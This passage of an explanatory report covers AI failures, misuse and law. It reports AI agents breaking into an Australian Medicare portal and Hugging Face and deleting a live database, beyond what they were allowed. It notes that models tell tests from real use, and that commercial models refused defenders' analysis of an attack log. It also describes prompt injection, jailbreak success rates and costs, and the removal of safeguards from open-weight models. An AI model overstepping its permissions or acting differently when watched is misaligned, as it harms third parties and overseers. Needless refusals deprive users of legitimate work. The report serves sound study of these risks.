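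If a person had done the same things, it would have been ordinary hacking. This was a model failure because no person chose the target or wanted the break-in, and the model did something its developer says it should not have done. That does not excuse OpenAI, which decided to run an experimental agent on the open internet with reduced safeguards. Services Australia could have prevented this break-in by fixing the flaw in its website, but the agent had already moved on from one agency that kept it out and might have moved on to another target again.

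### The arithmetic of long tasks

If each step of a task succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *n* steps succeed with probability *p* to the power *n*. At 99% per step, all 100 steps of a 100-step task succeed about 37% of the time.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

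Small improvements in reliability therefore make much longer tasks possible. This may help explain why agents have become useful so quickly and why people now leave them to work alone for longer.

A model's errors are not independent, partly because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose that 90% of tasks are easy, with 99.9% reliability per step, and 10% are hard, with 90.9%. The average reliability is 99% per step, but about 81% of 100-step tasks succeed, compared with about 37% if every step were 99% reliable, because the errors are concentrated in the hard tasks. Those fail almost every time, so running them again helps little. A second copy of the same model may also miss the mistake when it checks the work.

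Mistakes also affect later steps. An agent that misreads which database is live will make a series of decisions consistent with that error. But a coding agent that runs its program and sees it crash can fix the fault and still complete the task. The systems that Bengio and colleagues reviewed in early 2026 struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows.

A task's difficulty can affect the kind of errors a model makes as well as how many. OpenAI found that its agents behaved worst when they had plenty of time and a task that might be impossible, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The Medicare agent's search for a statistic it could not find fits that description fairly well. The formula gives every failure the same weight, so a report with a missing number counts as much as a break-in.

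### What the remedies leave unsolved

Better training addresses the causes most directly. It has produced models that admit ignorance more often and respond better to people in distress. But a chatbot that declines half of all questions may lose customers to one that guesses. A change meant to improve one kind of answer can also make another worse, as happened with GPT-4o and Gemini.

With retrieval, the application searches a collection such as a case-law database and passes the results to the model with the question, so the model need not rely on what it learned in training. This makes wholly invented citations less likely, but the model can still misread a real case or cite it for something it doesn't say. These errors are harder to catch than invented citations, because a lawyer who only checks that the case exists will find it. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025)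 tested 2024 versions of commercial legal research tools that use retrieval on more than 200 questions and found that they hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time.

Testing before release can find faults that developers think to look for. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over. Tests can also cause harm. The Medicare breach happened during internal training and evaluation, before release was being considered. OpenAI has reported that two outside testing partners found its models reaching the public internet during cyber evaluations, beyond the intended limits of the tests.

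Narrow permissions limit the damage an agent can do, whatever the reason for its mistake. Replit's agent could not have deleted the live database without access to it. But agents need access to be useful, and a company can set permissions only for its own systems. An agent allowed to browse the web can reach any public site, including one with an undiscovered flaw. In the World Internet Conference's assessment of 24 countries, fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for limiting AI systems' permissions and controlling their deployment.

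Human approval works well for rare and obvious decisions. Lemkin would surely have refused a request to delete the live database. But if an agent asks for permission every minute, its user will probably start approving requests without reading them, and nobody could approve each step of billions of training runs. A sensible compromise is to require approval only for actions that are hard to reverse, but the software then has to recognise them, and it might not recognise that removing one name from a waiting list is such an action.

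Someone monitoring an agent in real time can stop it partway through. In *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), security researcher Ax Sharma says that if OpenAI could not see its own agent probing someone else's system in real time, other companies should assume that they can't either without dedicated monitoring.

Rollback restores an earlier state. It recovered Lemkin's data and returned GPT-4o users to an earlier version of the model. It requires a backup that the agent cannot access, and it cannot make anyone forget confidential information or undo what a person did after a harmful conversation.

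### When an error becomes the user's fault

Users share the blame for an error when they had reason to check the output and were able to, but relied on it without checking. A lawyer who files a chatbot's citations unread shares the blame because lawyers know that courts depend on accurate citations, have access to legal databases, and charge clients for their judgement. Gunnarsson had the same duty to be accurate but was much less able to meet it, and the tribunal took this into account.

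A lawyer who relies on someone else's research still has a duty to check it. In *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, which the English High Court considered in June 2025, 18 of the 45 cases that the claimant's side cited did not exist. The claimant had done the research himself with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. The court referred the solicitor to the profession's regulator, even though he had not known that the cases were false. Citing them would have been misuse if he had known.

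Lemkin is less to blame by the same reasoning. He took a risk by letting an experimental tool work on live data, but he had told it to make no changes, and Replit had not yet built the separation that would have enforced that instruction. The reasoning gives almost no grounds for blaming a user in a mental health crisis. A warning that "AI can make mistakes" relies on the reader being able to step back and check, which a person with a delusion may be unable to do.

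Checking also takes time, and people usually buy the tool to save time. A company that advertises hours saved on legal research can expect some customers to skip the checking, which strengthens the case for verifying citations automatically.

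## When misuse exploits a weakness in the model

Jailbreaks require both a hostile person and a weakness in the model. The same is true of prompt injections, in which an outsider hides instructions in material the model will read, and of cases where somebody downloads an open-weight model and removes its safeguards to cause harm.

| | Jailbreak | Prompt injection | Open-weight model without its safeguards |
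|---|---|---|---|
| Who intends the harm? | The user | An outsider | Whoever alters the model for a harmful purpose, or a later user of the altered copy |
| What is the weakness? | Refusals and filters miss some harmful requests | The model cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from text it should only read | Anyone with the weights can retrain the model and leave out the filters |
| Who is hurt? | Usually a third party, such as a victim of malware | Usually the user, the user's employer, or people whose data they hold | Usually a third party, such as a woman in a fake sexual image |
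| Who could have prevented it? | The developer, and any deployer that runs its own filters and accounts | The developer, and the deployer that decides what the assistant may do | The developer, before release; afterwards mainly the sites that host altered copies |

Prompt injection differs from the other two because the person using the AI is usually a victim. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email, and one message contains a sentence telling the assistant to forward the user's files. The model has to recognise that sentence as text to summarise rather than an instruction to follow. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's own figures for one of its recent models, which failed to resist 0.01% of direct attempts to override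 its instructions and 2.87% of attempts hidden in outside content.

Cross also describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Hidden instructions could make the assistant leak data without the user doing anything. A deployer can reduce this danger without changing the model, for instance by requiring the user's approval before an assistant sends anything outside the company.

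### How safeguards against misuse work

Developers can intervene at several points between the training data and the finished answer. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 review from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, covers five practices: filtering the training data, further training, monitoring, access control and evaluation before release.

Models learn to refuse harmful requests through further training, in which the developer shows them such requests with suitable replies or rewards them for declining. A model trained this way tends to decline whatever resembles the examples, so it can refuse a request that nobody anticipated. Because it relies on that resemblance, it may still comply with a harmful request that is worded unusually.

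Filters are usually separate models. An input filter checks the request, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. The output filter can therefore catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking request. Early filters were crude. For example, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 flagged a prompt for an image of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat (Anderljung and Hazell, *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, 2023).

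Access limits apply to the user rather than the text. A company can check customers' identities, cap the number of requests, reserve some abilities for approved organisations, and ban accounts, as AI companies do with fraudsters. Many developers now combine several of these layers, so an attacker has to defeat all of them. But Bengio and colleagues find that attackers still succeed at a high rate.

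### What independent tests have found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests companies' safeguards by posing as an attacker. It looks for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests to the same model. AISI had found one for every system it had tested by December 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

Getting past safeguards had become harder, at least for the best-defended systems. On one leading system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness. On another, released six months later, developing a new attack took more than seven hours. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which developers guard against most heavily. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) compares five hours to get past safeguards against biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content.

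More capable models were not reliably harder to attack successfully. In data from a public contest, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort and money companies put into their defences.

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, found a very wide gap between companies. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it ran the same attacks against four models, using software that combined known techniques into several hundred thousand prompts. It counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as chemical weapons or hacking. FAR.AI then estimated how much an attacker with the same software would have to spend to find a universal attack.

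| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | $58 for one that worked in every field; $24 for hacking alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | None found; more than $14,000 |

The last two results are consistent with AISI's because FAR.AI assumed an attacker who puts in little effort, while AISI's specialists spent hours inventing a new attack. FAR.AI warns that finding no universal jailbreak in its test does not certify a model as secure, and that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others. Anthropic's and OpenAI's spending therefore protects the public less than it could while a comparable model costs $58 to break.

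The security startup Gray Swan later measured the chance that a single attempt gets a harmful answer. For requests about biological weapons, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both added in November 2026. In a public contest that month, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on a range of models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. About three-quarters of the contestants never succeeded.

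An attacker who can keep trying may succeed even when each attempt is unlikely to work. If each attempt had an independent 2.9% chance of success, 24 attempts would give a better than even chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that resists one wording will probably resist a close copy, while a skilled attacker learns from each refusal. A company can limit repeated attempts by suspending accounts after a few suspicious requests.

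### Open-weight models without their safeguards

Most of these layers stop working once a developer releases a model's weights. AISI reports that basic techniques remove even the refusals a model was trained to give, with few resources. Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

The potential harm grows as these models become more capable. AISI found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

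Filtering the training data is one of the more promising defences, because an attacker can't unlock knowledge the model never learned. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) tested this on models that work with proteins. Filtering was effective and selective, but the protection may not last if someone trains the model further on the missing material.

A developer can also estimate the worst case before release. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025) describes how the company trained its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The altered model still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "high" level of biological risk. The test is sensible because it copies what an attacker would do. But it relies on the training methods of 2025, and OpenAI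 cannot recall the model if someone finds better methods.

### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, safety does not depend on the model itself, although companies that test and train their models to resist misuse assume that it does at least partly. Their main example is a phishing email, which might tell an employee that a project deadline is close and ask them to open a link. The text is harmless, and a marketer could ask for a very similar message. The danger is on the linked page, which the model never processes.

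A more intelligent model would not solve this problem, because a fraudster can leave the purpose of an email out of the request. A model could refuse all phishing emails only if it refused to write emails at all. The same applies to political deception, since a propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context later. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model, where the attack arrives. For phishing, those are email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. The fraud research supports this conclusion, since three widely used content filters flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations.

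The argument is narrower than its title suggests, because it covers only misuse that doesn't break any safeguard. Narayanan and Kapoor treat jailbreaks as a separate problem that may be fixable. They also accept that some output, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, is harmful however it is used, and that models should refuse to produce it.

They first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person consented. They still think it is worthwhile for a model to refuse to generate any nude images, whereas refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify. xAI could have made a similar choice about Grok's edits of uploaded photographs.

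Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, accepts several of these points but rejects the general rule, arguing that each risk needs its own decision because some measures work best in the model and others in the application or its surroundings. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a new index of model safety that takes a similar approach. The index starts with harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, and leaves out subjects such as manipulation and bias, where the right response is a matter of judgement. It also rewards models for answering harmless requests of the same type, since a model that refused everything would otherwise get the top score. However, the harms it covers include offensive hacking, where harmful and legitimate requests can look alike.

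Developers also control access, which gives them some of the context that the model lacks. A company that runs its own model can see which account sent a request and the account's other requests, and it can require proof of a customer's profession. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree, since they think it is far easier to identify malicious users afterwards than to build safety into the model. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how many harms resemble child abuse images rather than phishing emails.

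Biological weapons are hard to classify. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that the information was already on the internet and that the laboratory work was the difficult part. AISI has since found that non-experts with access to leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a laboratory procedure with viruses as people with only the internet. A feasible plan is still far from a weapon, but the result weakens the argument that models add little and strengthens the case for safeguards in this field.

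### What safeguards cost legitimate users

Almost every measure against misuse also hinders some legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and suggest multiplying two ratios to judge it:

*Value ratio* = (number of misuses ÷ number of legitimate uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a legitimate use)

*Targetedness ratio* = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses wrongly caught) × (average effect on a misuse ÷ average effect on a legitimate use)

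If the product is above 1, the harm the measure prevents outweighs the value it destroys, leaving aside the cost of running it. Anderljung and Hazell's formula for targetedness fits their argument, but their definition in words is inverted, so a badly aimed measure would score higher.

The estimate can be difficult to make for requests about software flaws. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of the question "what are the most effective ways to hack this network?" A criminal might ask it, but so might a specialist whose job is to find the flaws before criminals do, and both need the same answer.

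In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while running with reduced safeguards in OpenAI's own tests. Safeguards on commercial models then hindered the company's investigation. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes how Hugging Face's staff wanted AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but the commercial models they tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that they ran themselves. Hugging Face now recommends that defenders keep a vetted model of their own for work that hosted models reject.

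According to Anderljung and Hazell, restrictions on what a model can do are most justified when the possible harm is great, later measures such as policing work badly, and legitimate users are hardly affected. Restricting an application that only undresses people in photographs is easy to justify because it has little legitimate value. Help with hacking can be very harmful, but restricting it will often block defenders too, unless the AI company knows who is asking. An approval process for security specialists would help, but it takes time that a company under attack may not have.

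### Why most alarms are false

Filters for misuse have the same difficulty as deepfake detectors, but malicious requests may be much rarer than fake images. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000,000 requests are malicious, and that a filter catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Malicious | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
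| All requests | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1%, are correct. Legitimate requests outnumber malicious ones by almost 10,000 to one, so a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than correct ones. If the filter wrongly flagged only 0.1% of legitimate requests, about 9% of its alarms would be correct. The error rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half of the alarms to be correct.

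A filter that blocks everything it flags would stop 101 legitimate requests for every malicious one. By Anderljung and Hazell's formula, this blocking is worthwhile only if the average malicious request does more than 101 times as much harm as a legitimate request does good. Blocking serious help with a biological weapon would easily meet that condition. Blocking a phishing email might not, particularly if the fraudster could write a similar one without the model.

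Account history improves the odds because malicious users tend to set off the filter repeatedly. Suppose the million requests come from 10,000 accounts, each of which sends 100, and five of those accounts send 20 malicious requests each. An honest account will set off one false alarm on average, and a malicious account will set off about 21. If the company investigates only accounts with at least ten alarms, it will almost certainly find all five. The chance that it investigates even one honest account is less than one in 1,000.

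That result is unrealistically good because the example assumes that honest users set off false alarms at random. A security specialist who asks about software flaws all day may set off as many alarms as a criminal, and a criminal can spread requests over many accounts. Investigators therefore also need other evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a disinformation campaign that has already appeared on social media and contains text from the model.

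Staged review reserves most of the intensive checking for doubtful cases. A fast filter screens every request, a slower and more accurate model checks those it flagged, and human reviewers examine what remains. If the second model passes on 95% of the correct alarms and 2% of the false ones, the reviewers receive about 94 correct alarms and 200 false ones. Nearly a third of their cases are then malicious, compared with 1% without the second model. However, the second model misses five malicious requests that the filter caught, and it helps less if the same wording gets past both.

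The response can also become stricter at each stage. A first alarm might lead only to closer monitoring, and the company might close an account only after a person has reviewed it. This works for fraud, which usually takes many messages. Where a single answer could do enormous damage, the company has to block at the first alarm, even though this will turn away many honest users.

### Misuse, failure or both?

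A successful jailbreak by someone who wants to cause harm should count as both misuse and a model failure. The user is misusing the model, and the model produces something that its developer said it would refuse. Classifying jailbreaks only as misuse, as Huwyler does, leaves out the failure that the developer can repair.

Security researchers already treat jailbreaks as defects to report and fix. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) states that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to grade jailbreaks by what they let an attacker do, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. Security specialists grade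 ordinary software flaws in a similar way.

Grading safeguards matters because none resists every attack, so a jailbreak alone is weak evidence that a developer was careless. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective. FAR.AI suggests that a model should at least withstand the attacks that competitors' models already withstand. By that standard, a jailbreak that costs $24 to find is a failure the developer could have avoided, while one that takes a specialist seven hours to invent may not be.

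Some related cases involve only misuse or only a model failure. A researcher who jailbreaks a model with the developer's permission reveals a failure without misusing the model. A fraudster who asks for an ordinary-looking email and gets one is misusing a model that works as promised. If somebody removes the refusals from an open-weight model in order to cause harm, that is usually only misuse, because the developer's description no longer applies to the altered copy. It would also be a failure if the developer had claimed that the refusals couldn't be removed. Releasing the weights may still have been a bad decision.

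A successful prompt injection is both misuse and a failure of the model. The outsider who planted the instructions is responsible for the misuse, but for the user, who gave the assistant an ordinary task, the product has failed.

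## Laws aimed at misuse

Some laws against misuse punish the offender, while others apply to the companies whose tools or services the offender used. The laws that apply to companies generally require less proof about anyone's state of mind. Fraud requires proof of dishonesty, but a toolmaker may be liable for abuse it should have foreseen, and a platform may be liable for leaving an image up after a complaint. A company can break a labelling rule without any wrongful purpose.

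### The person who misuses AI

Fraud law has needed little change because it doesn't depend on the method of deception. In the United States, wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property by deception, an intent to defraud, and an electronic communication that crosses state or national borders. The maximum sentence is usually 20 years. In England and Wales, the Fraud Act 2006 provides up to ten years in prison for anyone who dishonestly makes a false representation to gain something or cause a loss. Prosecutors don't have to show that anyone believed the lie. The Act also covers representations made to a machine, so using a copied face to get past a bank's automated identity check can be fraud.

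Impersonation without fraud is harder to punish. Since April 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has had a rule against posing as a government body or a business, and it can seek civil penalties from violators. The rule does not cover impersonation of private individuals, so it would not have applied to the imitation of Deborah Del Mastro's daughter's voice, although wire fraud law would. Newsroom America reports that in September 2026 the FTC asked for comments on whether to update the rule because the way online platforms optimise advertisements may help impersonation scams.

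Sexual deepfakes required new offences because many older laws assumed a real photograph. England and Wales added these offences in stages. The Online Safety Act 2023 made it a crime to share an intimate image, real or fake, without the consent of the person shown. Solicitors Journal's *Insufficient protection for victims of 'deepfake' media* puts the maximum sentence for the basic offence at six months in prison. More serious versions, such as sharing an image to humiliate someone, carry up to two years.

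Making an image and keeping it private remained legal. The Law Commission, which advises the government on reforming the law, had recommended against a crime of "making", and Solicitors Journal's *Deepfakes and the criminal law* explains that the harm was thought to come from publication or the fear of it. In Part 7 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, Parliament later made it an offence to intentionally create a fake intimate image of another adult if that person does not consent and the maker does not reasonably believe that they do. Prosecutors don't have to prove a motive, so saying it was a joke is not a defence.

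Under Part 1 of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, it is also an offence to ask somebody else to make such an image, even if nobody ever makes it and wherever in the world the person asked is. The accused has a defence if they can prove a reasonable excuse. Both offences came into force on 6 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, several weeks after the worst of the Grok episode. Only magistrates' courts can try them, which in practice limits the sentence to six months.

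Other countries allow much heavier sentences for the same conduct. In South Korea, the maximum is seven years for creating sexual deepfakes and three years for possessing or watching them, according to *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly (Bailie, 2026). Under Australian federal law, the maximum is six years for transmitting a sexual deepfake, or seven if the offender also created or altered it.

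The US Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, punishes people who publish fake intimate images. If the image shows an adult, prosecutors must prove that the accused knowingly published it online without consent, that it was not a matter of public concern, and that the accused intended or caused harm. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the person depicted is under 18. Making a fake image of an adult without showing it to anyone is not a crime under the Act, though state law may apply.

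### A conviction and an acquittal

Hugh Nelson, from Bolton in northern England, used software with an AI function to turn customers' ordinary photographs of real children into abuse images. He earned about £5,000 in 18 months. The police caught him after he offered to make a new character for an undercover officer for £80, and in October 2024 a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison. The charges did not depend on new AI legislation, because English law has covered "pseudo-photographs" of children since 1994, when Parliament was already worried about computer-edited images. Nelson had also encouraged others to rape children, so the sentence was not for the images alone.

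New Hampshire prosecutors lost their case against Steven Kramer, a political consultant, even though he admitted his part in a fake robocall. Two days before the state's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, telling them to save their vote for November. Kramer had paid a magician in New Orleans $150 to make the recording with voice-cloning software. He said he wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI.

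The state charged Kramer with voter suppression and with impersonating a candidate. The defence argued that the primary was not a real election, since the Democratic Party had refused to recognise it at the time, and that Biden was not a candidate because he had not put his name on the ballot. The recording also never gave Biden's name. In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of all 22 charges. Juries do not give reasons, so nobody can be sure which argument worked, but the state evidently had trouble fitting the facts to the offences. A better detector of cloned voices would not have helped the prosecution, because Kramer admitted commissioning the call.

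The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone services in the US, had more success with a narrower rule. In September 2024 it fined Kramer $6 million because the calls displayed a false caller ID, apparently belonging to a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. The telephone company that carried the calls agreed to pay $1 million. Neither outcome depended on whether Biden was a candidate. A prosecutor choosing between several offences may therefore do better with the one that describes a simple act, even if that act seems not to be the main wrong.

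### The maker of the tool

Liability is harder to justify for a toolmaker, who may never have met the offender and may sell the same product to thousands of honest customers. The European Union, the UK and the US have different rules on when a toolmaker is liable.

The EU's AI Act has banned certain practices since February 2025. One ban covers AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Another covers systems that exploit weaknesses such as age or disability. These bans suit a chatbot that a company has built to trick its customers, but hardly fit a general voice-cloning service that a stranger uses for fraud, because the deception comes from the stranger.

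In July 2026 the EU added a ban that deals with general tools more directly. It concerns AI systems that generate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, or that generate child sexual abuse material. It has applied since 2 December 2026, the date in European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The legal text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), bans a provider from putting such a system on the market in two situations:

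1. Making the material is the system's intended purpose.
2. The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

A "provider" in the Act is, roughly, whoever develops a system and offers it under their own name. The second situation matters most for big companies. A provider can break the rule without wanting anyone to make these images or knowing that a particular customer has done so. But one successful jailbreak should not be enough to prove a violation if the safeguards were adequate.

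According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), "adequate" safeguards should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely, even when users try foreseeable ways to get around them. Its examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering, and detecting abuse. The standard will rise as other companies improve their safeguards, similar to FAR.AI's proposal that a model should withstand the attacks its competitors withstand. A system that is meant to make intimate images must also have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. Asking the user to tick a box would probably not be enough, since the user is not the person depicted.

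The ban is popularly known as the ban on nudification apps, but it is narrower than that name implies. It doesn't cover cartoons, physically impossible bodies or realistic partial nudity in which the intimate parts don't show. It would often not cover edits that put a stranger in a bikini, which made up many of the pictures in the Grok wave. The companies could still face action over such pictures under data protection or platform law.

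The ban on using a system applies only to people who intend to make the prohibited material, not to those who produce it by accident. More broadly, the AI Act does not impose its duties on individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes, so national criminal law mainly governs cases such as a man making a fake nude of a neighbour at home. A separate EU directive requires member states, by June 2027, to criminalise publishing such images where doing so is likely to cause serious harm.

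Fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. A nudify site with a turnover of €1 million could be fined at most €70,000, which it might treat as a business expense. Authorities can also order the system off the market, which would hurt such a business more.

The Commission's AI Office enforces the ban against providers that built both the model and the application, and against systems inside very large platforms, with a few exceptions. It can inspect premises, order access to a system and impose daily penalties. National authorities supervise most other cases, including small sites that run on someone else's open-weight model. Victims can submit complaints or go directly to court, according to EUbusiness' *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps comes into force* (2026).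 The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, so it is not yet settled what "adequate" means in practice.

The UK has chosen a criminal offence that depends more on purpose. Section 99 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, *Purported intimate image generators*, applies to anyone who makes, adapts, supplies or offers to supply a thing "for use as" a generator of fake intimate images. The law firm Kingsley Napley says it targets providers and distributors of software designed to strip clothes from people in pictures. The offence easily covers a website that advertises undressing. It probably does not cover a general image editor with weak filters, unless prosecutors can show that somebody supplied it for that use. On 15 October, the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) introduced police guidance on the new offences.

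Prosecuting a company for such an offence has also become easier. Under another part of the same Act, a UK company can be criminally liable when one of its senior managers commits an offence, as International Business Times UK's *UK Firms Now on the Hook for Senior Managers' Crimes* (2026) reports. Before this change took effect in the summer of 2026, prosecutors had to tie most crimes to the very few people who counted as the company's "directing mind", which was difficult in a large firm.

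Under the Fraud Act, it is similarly a crime to make or supply an article knowing that it is designed or adapted for use in fraud, or intending it to be used in fraud. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. Someone who sells a chatbot advertised for phishing could be guilty, but the maker of an ordinary writing assistant would not be, even though fraudsters use such assistants every day.

### The Rytr case

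American regulators have tried to hold toolmakers liable under a theory called "means and instrumentalities". Under this theory, a company that gives others the means to mislead the public can violate the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, even if it deceives nobody itself. Courts have applied it since long before generative AI.

In September 2024 the FTC used the theory against Rytr, a small company whose AI service wrote emails, articles, customer reviews and other text. The FTC said in its complaint that the tool could produce detailed reviews from very little input and that some subscribers had generated hundreds or thousands of them. It also called the service unfair, arguing that it had practically no legitimate use. Rytr settled, and the final order of December 2024 banned it from offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials.

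A year later the FTC, under new leadership, withdrew the order. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reported the decision on 22 December. The law firm blog Inside Privacy describes it as the first FTC action under the White House's AI Action Plan, which required the agency to review old orders that might burden AI innovation.

The political background does not make the legal reasoning wrong. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists three situations in which the theory has applied: a supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, provides an inherently deceptive product, or knows or has reason to know that a customer will use its product to break the law. The new commissioners found none of these in the complaint against Rytr. The complaint did not allege that Rytr had written deceptive material itself, and it acknowledged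 that a customer could use the tool to draft an honest review. It also did not allege that anyone had published the thousands of reviews or that Rytr knew they were false.

The order also quotes an earlier dissent by Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, who warned that the theory would equally condemn anyone who makes "pencils, paper, printers, computers, smartphones". This comparison is weaker than the rest of the argument, because a pencil maker never sees what its customers write, whereas a company that runs an AI service can count how many reviews each account produces. Few honest people need a thousand reviews, so a count that high might give the company a reason to ask about the account, though it wouldn't prove fraud.

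The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit reads the decision as largely rejecting liability for neutral toolmakers unless they know or have reason to know of the unlawful use. A case with better evidence of such knowledge could therefore still succeed. If the FTC could show that a voice-cloning company had received repeated complaints about one customer's scam calls and kept serving that customer, the company would have trouble arguing that it was a neutral toolmaker.

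Under a test based on knowledge, a company that monitors its users carefully takes on more legal risk because it learns more. The phrase "reason to know" reduces the advantage of ignoring misuse, but prosecutors still have to show which warning signs the company saw or should have seen. The EU's test largely avoids this problem because it depends on foreseeable misuse and the quality of the safeguards. But it gives toolmakers less certainty, since they may find out only afterwards that a regulator considers their filters inadequate. The EU's approach seems better for intimate images, where legitimate uses are few and the harm is serious, but for a writing assistant it could easily lead companies to block ordinary work.

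### The service that spreads the content

Platforms often have an advantage over the police because they can remove content without first identifying who posted it. Legislators have to decide whether platforms must wait for a complaint before removing it.

Since 19 May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required websites and apps that mainly carry content from their users to let people report intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes. A request must identify the image, contain a signature and contact details, and state in good faith that the person depicted did not consent. After receiving a request, the platform has 48 hours to take the image down and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. A platform that fails to do this may have to pay more than $50,000 for each violation.

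The FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites in the week the duty began, according to Newsroom America. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) tells victims how to report a platform that misses the deadline. The rule's main advantage is that nobody has to prove who made the image. But the victim has to find the image first, and strangers can download and repost it many times in 48 hours. The duty to remove identical copies also may not cover cropped versions. The Act does not cover email or internet access providers, and whether it applies to messages in private groups depends on the service.

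The UK's Online Safety Act requires platforms to act before anyone complains. Since March 2025 they have had to assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content, take proportionate steps to prevent this, and remove illegal content quickly once they know about it. Sharing intimate images without consent is one of the "priority" offences, for which the duties are strictest. If a service ignores Ofcom, which enforces the Act, a court can order payment providers to stop dealing with it or internet companies to block it.

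Ofcom can find a platform's risk assessment or precautions inadequate without proving that a particular post was a crime. This makes the law more useful against mass misuse than thousands of prosecutions would be. It also makes the regulator's task slower and more technical, as its year-long investigation of X over Grok suggests. The British government evidently thinks that gaps remain. On 2 December 2026, it asked for evidence on what further action to take, in the Ministry of Justice's *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse* (2026).

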